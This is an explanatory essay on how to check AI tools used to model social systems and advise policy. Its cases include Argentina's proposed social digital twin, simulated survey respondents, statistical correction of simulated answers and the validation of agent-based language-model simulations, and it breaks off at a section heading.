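# Using AI to analyse global systems and advise policy: how to check the outputs before trusting them

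## What do these tools do, and what does it mean to check them?

Governments and researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) to study systems too large for anyone to observe whole, such as national economies, epidemics, armed conflicts and the opinions of an electorate. Some of the tools imitate people or populations. Others estimate the chance of future events, analyse data, or summarise research for officials who have to choose a policy. A wrong number, map or fluent page of text can look exactly like a right one. To tell them apart, a reader needs to check the output against the data and code that produced it, a second analysis by someone else, or what actually happened.

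### Argentina's social digital twin

On 22 May 2026 Argentina's Ministry of Human Capital, which oversees social, education and labour policy, announced a "Gemelo Digital Social" (social digital twin). A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real system, such as an engine or a road network, that engineers use to test changes before making them. The ministry proposed to test changes to social policy in the same way. Ámbito's *Capital Humano anunció el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial para políticas públicas* reports that the launch video described it as the first system that "helps to predict the future".

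Five days later the ministry issued a short statement and circulated a longer text. Rossi and García (2026), two opposition deputies who want Congress to summon the minister, reproduce the longer text in their draft resolution. According to this text, the twin can describe what is happening, explain why, predict what will happen if the government acts, and prescribe what the government should do. The text also lists questions for the twin, including what would follow from a given policy and which actions produce the best results.

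A minister would need different evidence to rely on each capacity. Suppose the state pays families a grant on condition that their children attend school. A description of who leaves school is reliable only if the records cover the population. Families who work informally and claim no benefits have few records in a ministry's databases, so someone would have to compare the twin's description with a census or household survey. Explanation is harder. Districts with more grants may have fewer dropouts because the grants work, or because well-run districts enrol more families and also have better schools. Prediction needs a record of forecasts written down before the event and scored afterwards. Prescription needs a correct estimate of what an untried policy would do, and a decision about what counts as a better result. The ministry's stated goal is "human capital", which it defines to include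 knowledge, habits, economic autonomy and social integration, and data alone can't determine how to weigh these against each other.

The ministry's two texts, as the deputies present them, report no validation. The longer one sets out a roadmap in four phases: a survey of the ministry's data, a meeting with outside partners, a data architecture, and a debate on technology, ethics and governance. None of the phases includes comparing the model's output with what happened. The texts also differ on the input. The short statement limits the project to anonymised and aggregate information available to the ministry, while the longer text describes large volumes of data from across the state and the private sector.

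Ministry sources told Ámbito for its article *Gemelo Social Digital* that the project was at a preliminary stage and had no deployment date. By 2 August, Celichini (2026) had reported in *Gemelo Social Digital*, in the newspaper La Nación, an admission from inside the ministry that "there is nothing", so there was no model to validate. Most of the questions that Rossi and García put to the minister concern personal data, contracts and legal control, and one asks which foreign precedents the ministry consulted and what results they had. Privacy is important, but protecting personal data does not ensure that a model's outputs are correct.

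### Five kinds of output

The ministry's texts mention simulation and artificial intelligence tools but do not specify which ones. The choice of tool matters because the outputs now in use fall into five kinds, and a test that suits one kind may be useless for another.

Some tools simulate people answering questions. Researchers give a language model, which is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, code or answers, a question and a sketch of a person (age, region, job, perhaps earlier survey answers or an interview transcript). The model writes the reply that such a person might give. Researchers repeat this for hundreds or thousands of sketches to produce a table that looks like the result of a survey. A check is easy to design because they can put the same question to real people.

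In a simulated society, the actors also interact. The older form is the agent-based model, in which many individual actors follow rules and the overall outcome emerges from their interactions. The modeller supplies a starting population, the rules and a description of who meets whom. The computer then moves every actor forward one step at a time and produces a path over time, such as infections per day or prices per month. To study a policy, the modeller changes one rule, runs the simulation again and takes the difference between the two paths as the policy's effect. In a language-model simulation, a term that also covers the simulated surveys above, a language model replaces the written rules and determines what each actor says or does. Even if each actor behaves realistically, the group may not, so the group's behaviour needs a separate test.

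Statistical risk models start from a table of past cases with known outcomes, such as every country in every month with its count of conflict deaths. An algorithm searches for the function that best predicts the outcome from the other columns. That function then gives a probability or an expected number for each new case. Some of these functions are short enough to write on a page. Others are black-box models, whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. Analysts can still test a black-box model against events, because they need only its forecasts and the outcomes.

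A language-model forecast starts with a question in ordinary words and a date by which the answer will be known, such as "Will this central bank raise its interest rate before the end of the year?" The system may first search for news, then it generates some reasoning and a probability. Many systems average several attempts. A language model has a training cutoff, the date after which no text was included in its training data. Tests on past questions can be misleading if the event happened before that date, because the training data may already include the outcome.

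The last kind is AI-written analysis, in which a language model answers a question using a dataset or a body of research. The model either writes and runs code to produce an estimate from the data, or finds documents, chooses which to use and summarises them in a report. Usually no later event will settle whether the result was right, so somebody has to check it by going back to the sources or redoing the analysis.

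Policy Atlas, a tool from the British innovation charity Nesta, finds and summarises evidence from around the world on policy questions. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which officials used it for several weeks on live questions, with 40 users so far at the Department of Health and Social Care and 10 at the Cabinet Office. Nesta collected usage data, messages from users, and short interviews with people who had completed real tasks. Users valued the tool for orienting themselves quickly and for seeing what other countries had tried. One research officer in the health department said it saved a great deal of time in finding evidence but did not change the time needed to understand and weigh it. Nesta sensibly concludes that the tool speeds up the search but does not replace an analyst, a systematic review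 or a full appraisal.

Interviews and usage data show whether officials find a tool useful, though interviews with people who finished a task leave out anyone who gave up. Both are weak evidence on whether the tool's summaries are accurate. To measure accuracy, a tester would have to give the tool a question for which specialists have already assembled the evidence, then count what it missed and misreported. Nesta's interviews with people who had worked at the centre of government pointed to demand for a defensible top-line view and for material that can go straight into a briefing. Measuring accuracy is more important because text in that form invites automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

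### The vocabulary of checking

"Check" can refer to any test, including verification and validation, which people often confuse. The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guidance on the quality of official analysis, defines verification as checking that an analysis is free of errors and satisfies its specification. Validation means checking that the analysis is appropriate and fit for the purpose it is being used for, which includes whether it matches the real world well enough.

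Suppose the Argentine ministry did build a model to forecast how many pupils in each district will leave school next year. If the code divides by last year's enrolment where the specification calls for this year's, verification should catch the mistake. If the code is correct but the data cover only children whose families receive a grant, the analysis can pass verification and still mislead a minister who wants a figure for all children. Validation should catch that problem.

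| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Getting the same result again from the same data and code, or from the same described method | A second analyst runs the ministry's code on the ministry's data and also gets 4,200 dropouts. |
| Replication | Testing the same claim again with new data or an independently built analysis | A university team builds its own model from school registers and finds the same districts at the top of the list. |
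| Multiverse analysis | Running every defensible version of an analysis to see whether the conclusion survives | The team repeats the work for each reasonable definition of "leaving school" and counts how often the ranking changes. |
| Baseline | A simple prediction that a tool must beat to show that it adds anything | "Same as last year" misses by two percentage points on average, so a model that misses by three is worse than no model. |
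| Leakage | Information about the answers reaching the model before the test, which makes the score too good | One column in the data holds the date on which a pupil left, which schools fill in only for pupils who have gone. |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies | Of 1,000 pupils to whom the model gives a 20% risk, about 200 leave. |

Passing one of these tests gives little assurance about the others. A second analyst will reproduce the results of a model with leakage exactly, because they are using the same faulty column. A forecaster who gives every pupil the national dropout rate will be well calibrated if that rate holds steady, but the forecasts will be useless for deciding where to send help.

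Results from language models are harder to reproduce because the models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. In its guidance, the Government Analysis Function does not expect exact matches from methods with a random element, but it does expect a repeated analysis to give results within the range expected for the method. For a language model, that means running the question many times and reporting how much the answers vary. The Function also calls for more assurance when a method is untried, as most language-model tools currently are.

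### Why social systems are hard to check

A bridge engineer can break one test beam after another, but nobody can rerun history to test a model of a global system. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to each of ten unrelated events, and seven of them happen. A person tossing a coin ten times would get seven or more heads about one time in six, so the result could be luck. With a hundred events and seventy hits, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, because a coin would do as well less than once in ten thousand attempts. A weather service collects a hundred outcomes in a few months, but it may take decades to collect as many for a model of government defaults. Twenty countries in one pandemic don't count as twenty separate tests, because the same shock hit all of them.

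People also react to forecasts. If an epidemic forecast predicts that hospitals will overflow, enough people may stay at home that the hospitals cope, and the forecast then scores badly because the public believed it. A forecast that a bank will fail can have the opposite effect, seeming accurate because it started a run on the bank. Comparing a published forecast with the outcome therefore partly measures the effect of publishing it.

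Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government did not adopt. Economists call this missing outcome the counterfactual. Randomised trials can estimate it for some questions. If officials draw lots to decide which districts receive a school grant, they can use the districts without it to estimate roughly what would have happened in the others. But they can't do this with a country's interest rate, which applies everywhere at once, and a grant that works in fifty districts may do less when every district has it and the classrooms fill up.

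The economist Robert Lucas identified a further difficulty in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The large economic models of his day consisted of equations fitted to past data, such as one relating household spending to income. Lucas pointed out that these equations reflected decisions people made while expecting a certain kind of policy. When the policy changes, people change their decisions, and the equations no longer fit.

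Inflation and unemployment, one of Lucas's own cases, show how this works. Imagine an economy in which, in per cent,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose inflation has moved unpredictably around 2% for years, and everybody expects 2%. The data then fall along a line on which each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. An analyst who treats that line as a set of policy options will tell the government that 6% inflation will bring unemployment down to 3%. When the government tries this, people come to expect 6%, the gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and unemployment returns to 5%. The advice was wrong even though the analyst's code had no errors and the line fitted history well. The line would even have kept forecasting correctly if the government had left policy alone.

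More data from the old policy would have made the analyst's line more precise and left the advice just as bad. This bears on the claim in the Argentine ministry's longer text that the twin will predict and prescribe better as it gains data. Infobae's *Gemelos digitales* (2026), an Argentine opinion column, objects more broadly that a model with only historical data extrapolates, and so fails when something has no precedent. Its example is Virtual Singapore, a digital twin of the city that, according to the column, could not foresee behaviour during the pandemic. The column offers no measurements, so the example illustrates the objection without establishing it. Lucas's objection is narrower and more useful because it identifies which relationships to distrust, namely those that depend on what people expect the government to do. How far those relationships shift is a separate empirical question,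 since a small change to a form may hardly affect them.

### Good enough for what?

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), by Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, takes the doubt further. The paper is about models of natural systems such as groundwater, and it uses "verify" to mean "prove true", a stricter sense than in the British guidance. It argues that nobody can verify a model of an open system, one in which influences from outside the model affect the result. The modeller never knows all the inputs, and different models can fit the same observations, sometimes because two errors cancel out. A successful prediction does not prove a model true either, since a false model can also predict correctly. A model can still be confirmed to a degree, and more numerous and varied successes give stronger grounds for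 confidence, but they never amount to proof.

The argument also applies to societies. Suppose there are two models of an epidemic during a lockdown. In one, each infected person would normally infect three others, and the lockdown has cut contacts by 60%. In the other, the normal figure is two and the cut is 40%. Both give 1.2 new infections per case, so they reproduce the same curve of past cases, and that curve can't be used to tell them apart. If the government then lifts the lockdown, one case leads to 243 new cases in the fifth round of infection under the first model and 32 under the second, ignoring immunity.

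The usual reply is that a model does not have to be true as long as it is good enough for a stated use. The British guidance uses "validation" in this sense. A hospital manager who wants to know how many beds to prepare next week, with the lockdown still in force, can use either of the two epidemic models. A minister deciding whether to end the lockdown cannot rely on them, because at least one is badly wrong about what would happen and the past data are not enough to tell which. Validating a model for the manager's purpose therefore does not validate it for the minister's. The Government Analysis Function similarly notes that reused work may need to be verified and validated again for its new purpose.

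The reply helps only if somebody states the model's use before the test, and narrowly enough that the model could fail. The Argentine ministry's phrase, "simulating public policies", is too vague for that. A narrow enough claim would be that the twin will forecast next year's dropout rate in each province with a smaller average error than if last year's figures were used as the forecast. One school year would begin to test this. Passing would only justify using the twin for that forecast. Advice to change the grant would need evidence from cases where somebody changed it, such as an earlier reform, a neighbouring country or a trial.

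A cautious minister should still use models. Geoff Mulgan observes in *Knowledge Twins* (2026) that every part of any government already rests on some model of how the world works, whether or not anyone has written it down. A minister's hunch about school grants is one such model, and it is harder to test than a program. The fair comparison for a new tool is with the hunch or spreadsheet it would replace.

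Language-model simulations are attractive because they seem to avoid the Lucas critique. A fitted equation cannot respond to a rule that did not exist when the data were collected, but a researcher can give a simulated parent the terms of a new grant and get an answer. This helps only to the extent that the answer resembles what actual parents would say and do.

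## Do simulated people answer as real people do?

To ask a simulated parent about a new school grant, a researcher first has to describe the parent to the language model. The simplest method uses demographic labels. The researcher writes a prompt (the text that goes into the model) describing, say, a 34-year-old mother of two in Córdoba who works informally, then adds the survey question with its answer options and asks which one she would choose. The model has no record of her, so it generates an answer based on what is associated with those labels in its training text. To represent a whole country, the researcher draws combinations of labels in the same proportions as in a census.

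A researcher can give the model more information about a person by listing their answers to earlier survey questions in the prompt before asking the new one. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) does this with the OECD's survey of adult skills to simulate how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy. A researcher can also paste in the transcript of a long interview, which can include details a questionnaire may leave out, such as why somebody left a job. If the transcript already contains the person's answer to the new question, the model only has to copy it, so a fair test requires the researcher to remove every passage that gives the answer away.

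### Echo, a government example

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built a tool called Echo to test announcements before the public sees them. An officer pastes in a draft, with any images, and Echo generates reactions from several personas based on transcripts of real focus groups. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026, illustrates the purpose with a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home. The poster showed women cleaning and home-schooling while the only man sat on a sofa, and the British government withdrew it within days.

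GovTech describes a trial on a sample Budget announcement, a $2 billion top-up to a scheme that helps employers pay for wage increases. A small-business-owner persona objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on manpower. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. A press office would probably want to hear both points early.

The trial is weak evidence that real citizens would have raised these objections. The owner's objections matched concerns that employers had voiced in earlier focus groups, but Echo's personas are based on focus-group transcripts, so the match may show only that the tool can repeat its source material. A better test would put the same draft to a new focus group, then count how many of the group's objections Echo had anticipated, how many it had missed, and how many of Echo's objections nobody in the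 group shared. GovTech itself advises officers to treat the reactions as hypotheses and take them to a focus group.

### What the Stanford figure of 85% measured

In the best-known test of simulated respondents, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, producing transcripts that averaged 6,491 words. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes, along with a personality questionnaire, five economic games with real money and five experiments. Two weeks later they answered again. The researchers gave a language model each person's transcript and compared its answers with that person's.

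In the 2024 version of the study, the simulations reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves. *Conditional Endorsement* reports the comparison in full. Pereira and Xing, two researchers in Singapore, shorten it to "85 per cent accuracy" in their commentary *AI use needs a cautionary pause*. That is a much stronger claim, because people are inconsistent. If participants repeat 80% of their answers after two weeks, a simulation that matches 68% of their answers scores 85% (68 ÷ 80).

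Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since a simulation can hardly be expected to predict an answer that the person would change within two weeks. But the ratio also makes weak methods look better. Park and colleagues rewrote the paper in autumn 2026 with results from a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which allow simple baselines to be put on the same scale. The last column below divides each score by 79.5%, the rate at which participants gave the same answers again.

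| Source of the answers | Survey answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic labels | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from earlier survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

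Predicting that everyone will give the most common answer scores 75% on the relative scale. Adding demographic labels, the cheapest method, raises the score by about one point. Interviews and survey records add much more, and seem nearly interchangeable on this survey.

Decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, did as well as the best of these simulations, matching 72.6% of answers. They sort people by yes-or-no splits on their demographics and other survey answers. The trees had to learn from other participants' answers to the question being predicted, while the simulations had seen none. The case for a language model is therefore strongest for questions that no real sample has been asked, but there are no real answers yet to check those predictions against.

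The model did worse on economic games, in which participants decided how much money to keep, share or entrust to somebody else. Its average error was 0.27 with demographic labels and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers combined, compared with 0.21 when participants repeated the games themselves. The two-hour interviews therefore helped the model predict people's stated views on politics and religion, but not their decisions about money. A ministry that wants to know whether parents will keep a child in school in return for a grant needs to predict this kind of decision.

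### Getting the shares right

Governments usually need to know how many people hold a view, not which people hold it. A simulation can get individual answers wrong and still get the total right if its errors cancel out. By contrast, the baseline that gives everyone the most common answer matches 59.3% of individual answers but would make every question look unanimous.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests the simulated shares for groups of Europeans. It measures error by adding up the gaps between the real and simulated share for each answer option and halving the total. An error of 0.05 means that 5 in every 100 respondents would have to change their answer for the two results to match. The simulation's error was 0.045 on questions held back from training, though the training data included the same survey families. A statistical model based on demographics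 had an error of 0.051. The crudest baseline, which used the national result for every group, had an error of 0.056, so the simulation improved on it by only about one respondent in 100.

The simulation did better on the direction of differences between groups, such as whether older people favour a measure more than younger people do. It was right 84.3% of the time, against 76.8% for the statistical model. A guess of "no difference" counts as half right, so a method with no information would score 50%. The 84.3% also comes from survey families in the training data. On new questions, the specially built model had an error of 0.047, while two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, had lower errors of 0.037 and 0.033.

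Researchers at Prolific, an online survey platform, were more sceptical. They surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer topics, then tried to reproduce the results with personas given anything from no information to demographics plus interview transcripts. They recommend simulation for exploratory work but not as a substitute for measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Prolific has a commercial interest in human respondents, but the recommendation is close to the one GovTech gives for its own tool.

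### Can a model predict an experiment nobody has published?

To help an official choose between two versions of a letter, a researcher can simulate an experiment by showing one version to half of the personas and the other to the rest, then comparing the answers. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) simulated 156 published experiments in *A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments*. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review of how researchers validate simulated participants, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report that the models in that study reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. Each figure is the highest rate across several models, so the two may not belong to the same model. If one model had both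 rates, it would produce a "significant" result about as often for a letter that makes no difference as for one that works.

Published experiments also risk leakage, because the model may have read the results during training. New experiments avoid this, but few researchers have used them. Anthis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies comparing language models with human participants and found only one that compared model and human predictions on new scenarios. That study was *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), by Hewitt, Ashokkumar, Ghezae and Willer, who simulated 70 preregistered survey experiments. They published *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* in Nature in 2026. According to Hullman and colleagues, the correlation between simulated and human effects was roughly 0.85 in one of the two large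 comparisons (Cui's and Hewitt's) and 0.5 in the other. In both, the simulated effects were too large on average. A simulation like this can help rank ten letters, but its estimate of the top letter's benefit is unreliable.

The strictest test of unpublished results is Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the effects directly, without using personas. She kept only studies whose findings first became public after the models' training cutoffs, and the models could not search the web. Excluding the earlier studies mattered because the models recalled results for some of them.

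The comparison included 862 forecasts from 21 papers for GPT-6 Astra, the newest model. Their median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome that applies to half of the population. Predicting the average effect of the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082, or about 4.1 points. GPT-6 Astra's mean error was 0.098, nearly twice its median, and a few papers accounted for much of it. An official using such forecasts should therefore expect most of them to be close and an occasional one to be badly wrong.

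Vivalt's result is useful to anyone who wants a first estimate before paying for a trial. It is little evidence of how well models simulate people, since a model may have learned that text-message reminders usually have small effects and still be unable to answer as a particular recipient would. The reverse inference also fails. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that simulated answers can look like real survey data and still give the wrong effect.

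### Where the simulated answers go wrong

Simulated people's answers vary less than real people's. Suppose real parents rate a grant from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and simulated parents with a standard deviation of 1.5. If a new leaflet raises both averages by 0.6 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations among the real parents and 0.4 among the simulated ones. The simulation gets the change in the average right but doubles the standardised effect. It will also include too few parents who strongly oppose the grant, and those may be the people a minister most needs to hear about.

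Simulated people's answers are also too consistent. Park and colleagues found that simulated people's attitudes line up with one another, and with political ideology, more closely than real people's do. Conservatives who like welfare grants, for example, are therefore rarer in the simulation than in the country. Compared with using demographic labels alone, adding interviews and survey answers closed 57% of the gap between simulated and real people in variation and 60% of the gap in ideological sorting. It also closed an estimated 46% of the gap in the size of experimental effects, though this estimate is very uncertain (27% to 73%). It did not reduce another fault, the tendency of simulated players in economic games to choose the option that earns the most.

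Small changes of wording can also alter a model's output. Real respondents react to wording too, which is why survey designers test questions, but there is no reason to expect models and people to react in the same way. A single simulated percentage may therefore depend on a phrase that no human respondent would notice. Researchers can easily check for this by running several phrasings and reporting the range of results.

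The errors are larger for some groups than for others. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which models predicted less accurately, or varied less, for historically disadvantaged groups, older people and others who are poorly represented online. In Cui, Li and Zhou's experiments, the share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. In *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that when the prompt gave a model an identity, its answers tended to resemble what outsiders expect of the group more than what its members say. The informal workers who hardly appear in Argentina's ministry databases probably wrote little of the training text either, so a simulation may be least accurate for the families that the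 ministry knows least about.

Even small errors can mislead when they differ between groups. Suppose real support for the grant is 60% among informal workers and 56% among formal ones, and a simulation puts the first group 3 points too high and the second 3 points too low. If the groups are equally large, the overall figure is exactly right, but the gap between them appears to be 10 points instead of 4, and a minister might redesign the grant as a result. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time. An analysis that treated those labels as human answers still had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

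### Heuristic validation and statistical calibration

Researchers usually justify simulated answers by showing that the simulation matches people on some questions, then using it alone on related questions for which there are no human answers. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. Anyone who cites the Stanford figure of 85% in support of a new simulated poll is using this method.

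Generalising from the old questions to the new ones requires two assumptions, which Hullman and colleagues take from an analysis by Ludwig and colleagues (2025). The first is that there is no leakage, meaning that the model has not trained on the test questions or on others from the set the researcher wants to generalise to. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so in practice the researcher is restricted to questions written after the training cutoff, unless they list every question of interest in advance and test a random sample of them. The second assumption is that replacing human answers with simulated ones leaves the quantity of interest unchanged. For a difference between groups, this means that the errors must not vary with the group, as they did in the informal workers example. This is very hard to show without human answers to the new question, and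 a researcher who has enough of those does not need the simulation.

Researchers who use statistical calibration assume that the simulation is biased. (Calibrating a forecaster's probabilities is something different.) They put the new question to a modest sample of real people, simulate those same people, and use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated answers. The model doesn't have to be accurate, but three conditions must hold. The real sample and the simulated profiles must come from the same population, or the researchers must reweight them to match. The model must not have trained on the sample's answers. The sample must be large enough to estimate the bias. If the real respondents are volunteers from an online panel and the simulated ones represent the whole country, the correction removes the error for people who join online panels, which may differ from the error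 for the whole country.

Echo falls under neither approach. Its output only suggests questions for a focus group, so a wrong simulated reaction wastes some of the group's time. The exaggerated effects still matter, because if Echo finds a problem in every draft, an officer can't use it to decide which draft to fix.

### A correction, step by step

Suppose a ministry simulates 10,000 adults, and 62% of them support a new grant. It also asks 200 real people, chosen at random from the same population, and 52% support it. It then simulates those 200 people from their own profiles, and 60% of the simulated versions support it. The 200 pairs of real and simulated answers divide as follows:

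| | Real person says yes | Real person says no |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated version says yes | 46% | 14% |
| Simulated version says no | 6% | 34% |

The simulation overstates support among the 200 by 14 − 6 = 8 points. Taking 8 points from the 62% gives a corrected estimate of 54%. The same calculation can start from the real people. In the version that Hullman and colleagues present, it is

corrected estimate = real share − λ × (simulated share of the 200 − simulated share of the 10,000).

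The number λ sets the simulation's weight. With λ = 1, the estimate is 52 − (60 − 62) = 54. The 200 happen to look slightly less favourable to the grant than the larger simulated group, so the method raises the human result by 2 points.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the pairs. Each pair's score is the real answer minus the simulated one, which is +1 for 6% of pairs, −1 for 14% and 0 for the rest. The variance of these scores is 0.20 − 0.08² ≈ 0.194. Dividing by 200 and adding the small contribution of the 10,000 simulated answers (0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000) gives about 0.00099, and the square root of that is a standard error of about 3.1 points. With only the 200 real answers, the standard error is the square root of 0.52 × 0.48 / 200, or about 3.5 points. A survey without simulation would need about 250 people to reach 3.1 points, so the 10,000 simulated answers reduce the error about as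 much as 50 extra respondents would.

Without the real sample, a 95% confidence interval computed from the simulated answers alone would have run from 61% to 63%. The corrected interval runs from about 48% to 60%. The first is much narrower because it reflects only how much the simulated answers vary and leaves out the 8-point bias. Simulating a million adults would hardly narrow the corrected interval, because with these 200 pairs and λ = 1, its precision can't exceed that of about 258 real respondents.

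An analyst can do better by choosing the λ that makes the standard error smallest. That λ is about 0.6 here, which gives an estimate of 53.2%, a standard error of 2.8 points and the equivalent of about 110 extra respondents. Choosing λ this way also protects against a bad simulation. If the simulated answers had no relation to the real ones, the best λ would be zero, which ignores the simulation, while λ = 1 would raise the standard error to about 5 points.

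The simulated answers in this example track the real ones better than simulated answers have in practice. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues (2025) added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) gained up to 14% on two large social surveys, using 100 human responses. A 14% gain would make 200 respondents as informative as 228, and for many surveys it would be simpler to interview another 28 people. Newer models may do better, but people's own inconsistency limits how much any model can add. The correction makes more sense where each respondent is expensive, as in a health trial. A ministry that wants a separate figure for informal workers still needs enough of them in the real sample to estimate the bias for that group.

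### The Aaru "findings"

In March 2026 the American news outlet Axios cited "findings" by an AI start-up, Aaru, about public trust in doctors and nurses. Pereira and Xing recount that these later proved to be computer simulations and that Aaru had surveyed no real people. Critics objected that readers could be misled. Aaru's percentages may have been close to what a real survey would have found, or 8 points out like the ministry's, and readers of the article couldn't have known which. A narrow margin of error would not have helped them, because ten thousand simulated answers produce one even if no real people were surveyed.

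## Does a simulated society behave like the real one?

A survey asks each person a question once, alone, but parents who hear about a school grant talk to their neighbours, see whether the first payments arrive, and change their minds. A simulated society can include this because its parents interact.

### How a simulation runs

Suppose a ministry wants to simulate 1,000 families in one town during the first year of a grant. The program keeps a record for each parent, called the state, with the family's income, whether the child is in school and which other parents they know. It also keeps a memory, which is a written log of what has happened to that parent so far. Every simulated month then follows the same steps:

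1. The program chooses which parents act this month, and in what order.
2. It selects what each of them can see, such as a notice from the school and messages from two neighbours.
3. It puts the parent's description, state, memories and new information into a prompt, and the language model picks an action from a list: apply for the grant, send the child to work, message a neighbour, or do nothing.
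4. The program carries out the action. A payment raises the family's income, and a message goes into the neighbour's memory.
5. It counts the children in school and starts the next month.

The language model does only the third step. Programmers write the rest and make many choices that a reader of the final graph never sees, such as how many past events each simulated parent remembers. Because the results also vary by chance, the ministry would need many runs with the grant and many without it.

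### Accurate individuals, wrong total

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a small difference between individuals can change what a crowd does. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to parents deciding whether to apply for a grant. In a group of 100 parents, one might apply regardless, another only after seeing one applicant, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first application then triggers the second, the second triggers the third, and eventually all 100 apply.

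Suppose a simulation gets 99 of the parents exactly right, but has the parent who needed to see one other applicant wait for two. The first parent applies, nobody follows, and the simulated total is 1 instead of 100.

Researchers have found that simulated survey answers vary less than real ones, which could have the same effect. If the simulated parents have the right average threshold but only half the real spread, their thresholds run from about 25 to 74. Nobody is willing to go first, so nobody applies. Few real towns are this sensitive to small differences. Many individual errors cancel out when people decide independently, but one error can spread to everyone when people copy each other.

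Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, worry more about the steps the language model does not perform. They argue that researchers too often treat a society as a network of agents (the simulated actors) exchanging messages, when much of what people do depends on what institutions allow, reward and show them. The same population can behave very differently under another voting rule or another way of ranking posts. In the simulated town, the conversations between parents could be perfectly realistic, but the simulation could still pay every grant on time when the real office pays three months late.

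This matters most when the policy works through an institution. Suppose the ministry plans to double its checks on school attendance. If the simulation has no inspectors, the programmer can only add a sentence to each prompt saying that checks have doubled, and any effect is the model's reaction to that sentence. Li and Tao argue this but don't measure how often such omissions change a result. A ministry can still check whether the thing it plans to change exists in the simulation outside the prompt.

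### What 35 studies counted as validation

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) is the most careful survey of how researchers validate these simulations. Larooij and Törnberg searched Scopus on 27 March 2025, found 209 papers, and then checked the reference lists of the relevant ones. They included studies that used language models to generate the behaviour of several interacting agents and aimed to reproduce human social behaviour. They excluded studies of isolated respondents and of agents that cooperate on a task such as writing software. This left 35 papers.

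Fifteen of the 35 studies relied solely on subjective assessment, and 22 used it as their main method. Some asked experts or paid online workers whether the agents seemed believable. Others asked a language model, which is close to using the simulation to check itself. Subjective assessment also includes loosely comparing the outcome with a well-known social pattern, such as people clustering with others who agree with them. That is slightly better evidence than an impression of realism, but the language model's training data probably described the pattern, so the model may be reproducing that description.

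About half of the studies made some comparison with outside evidence, such as real social media posts or experiments with people. Larooij and Törnberg found that even these comparisons often didn't test whether the model suited its purpose. For example, a study of how a platform's algorithm affects its users might show that simulated posts read like real ones, when it needs to check whether simulated users share and follow as real users do. One of the reviewed studies did compare behaviour, by looking at the herd effect on Reddit, where early likes or dislikes sway later reactions. It found a stronger effect among the agents than among people.

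Most of the 35 studies also drew their conclusions from a single run. Cost may be one reason. Larooij and Törnberg work through a small example in which 100 agents each interact 10 times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. At June 2025 prices, that cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the stronger GPT-4.1, a run cost $100 and the whole exercise $100,000. (The review says half a million, but that doesn't follow from its own prices.)

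One person classified all the papers, so another reader might have counted a few of them differently. The search is also 18 months old, and the field is changing quickly. Even so, the 15 studies only judged whether their simulations were believable, which gives a ministry no way to tell how wrong the simulations might be.

### A change of layout that moved cooperation by 76 points

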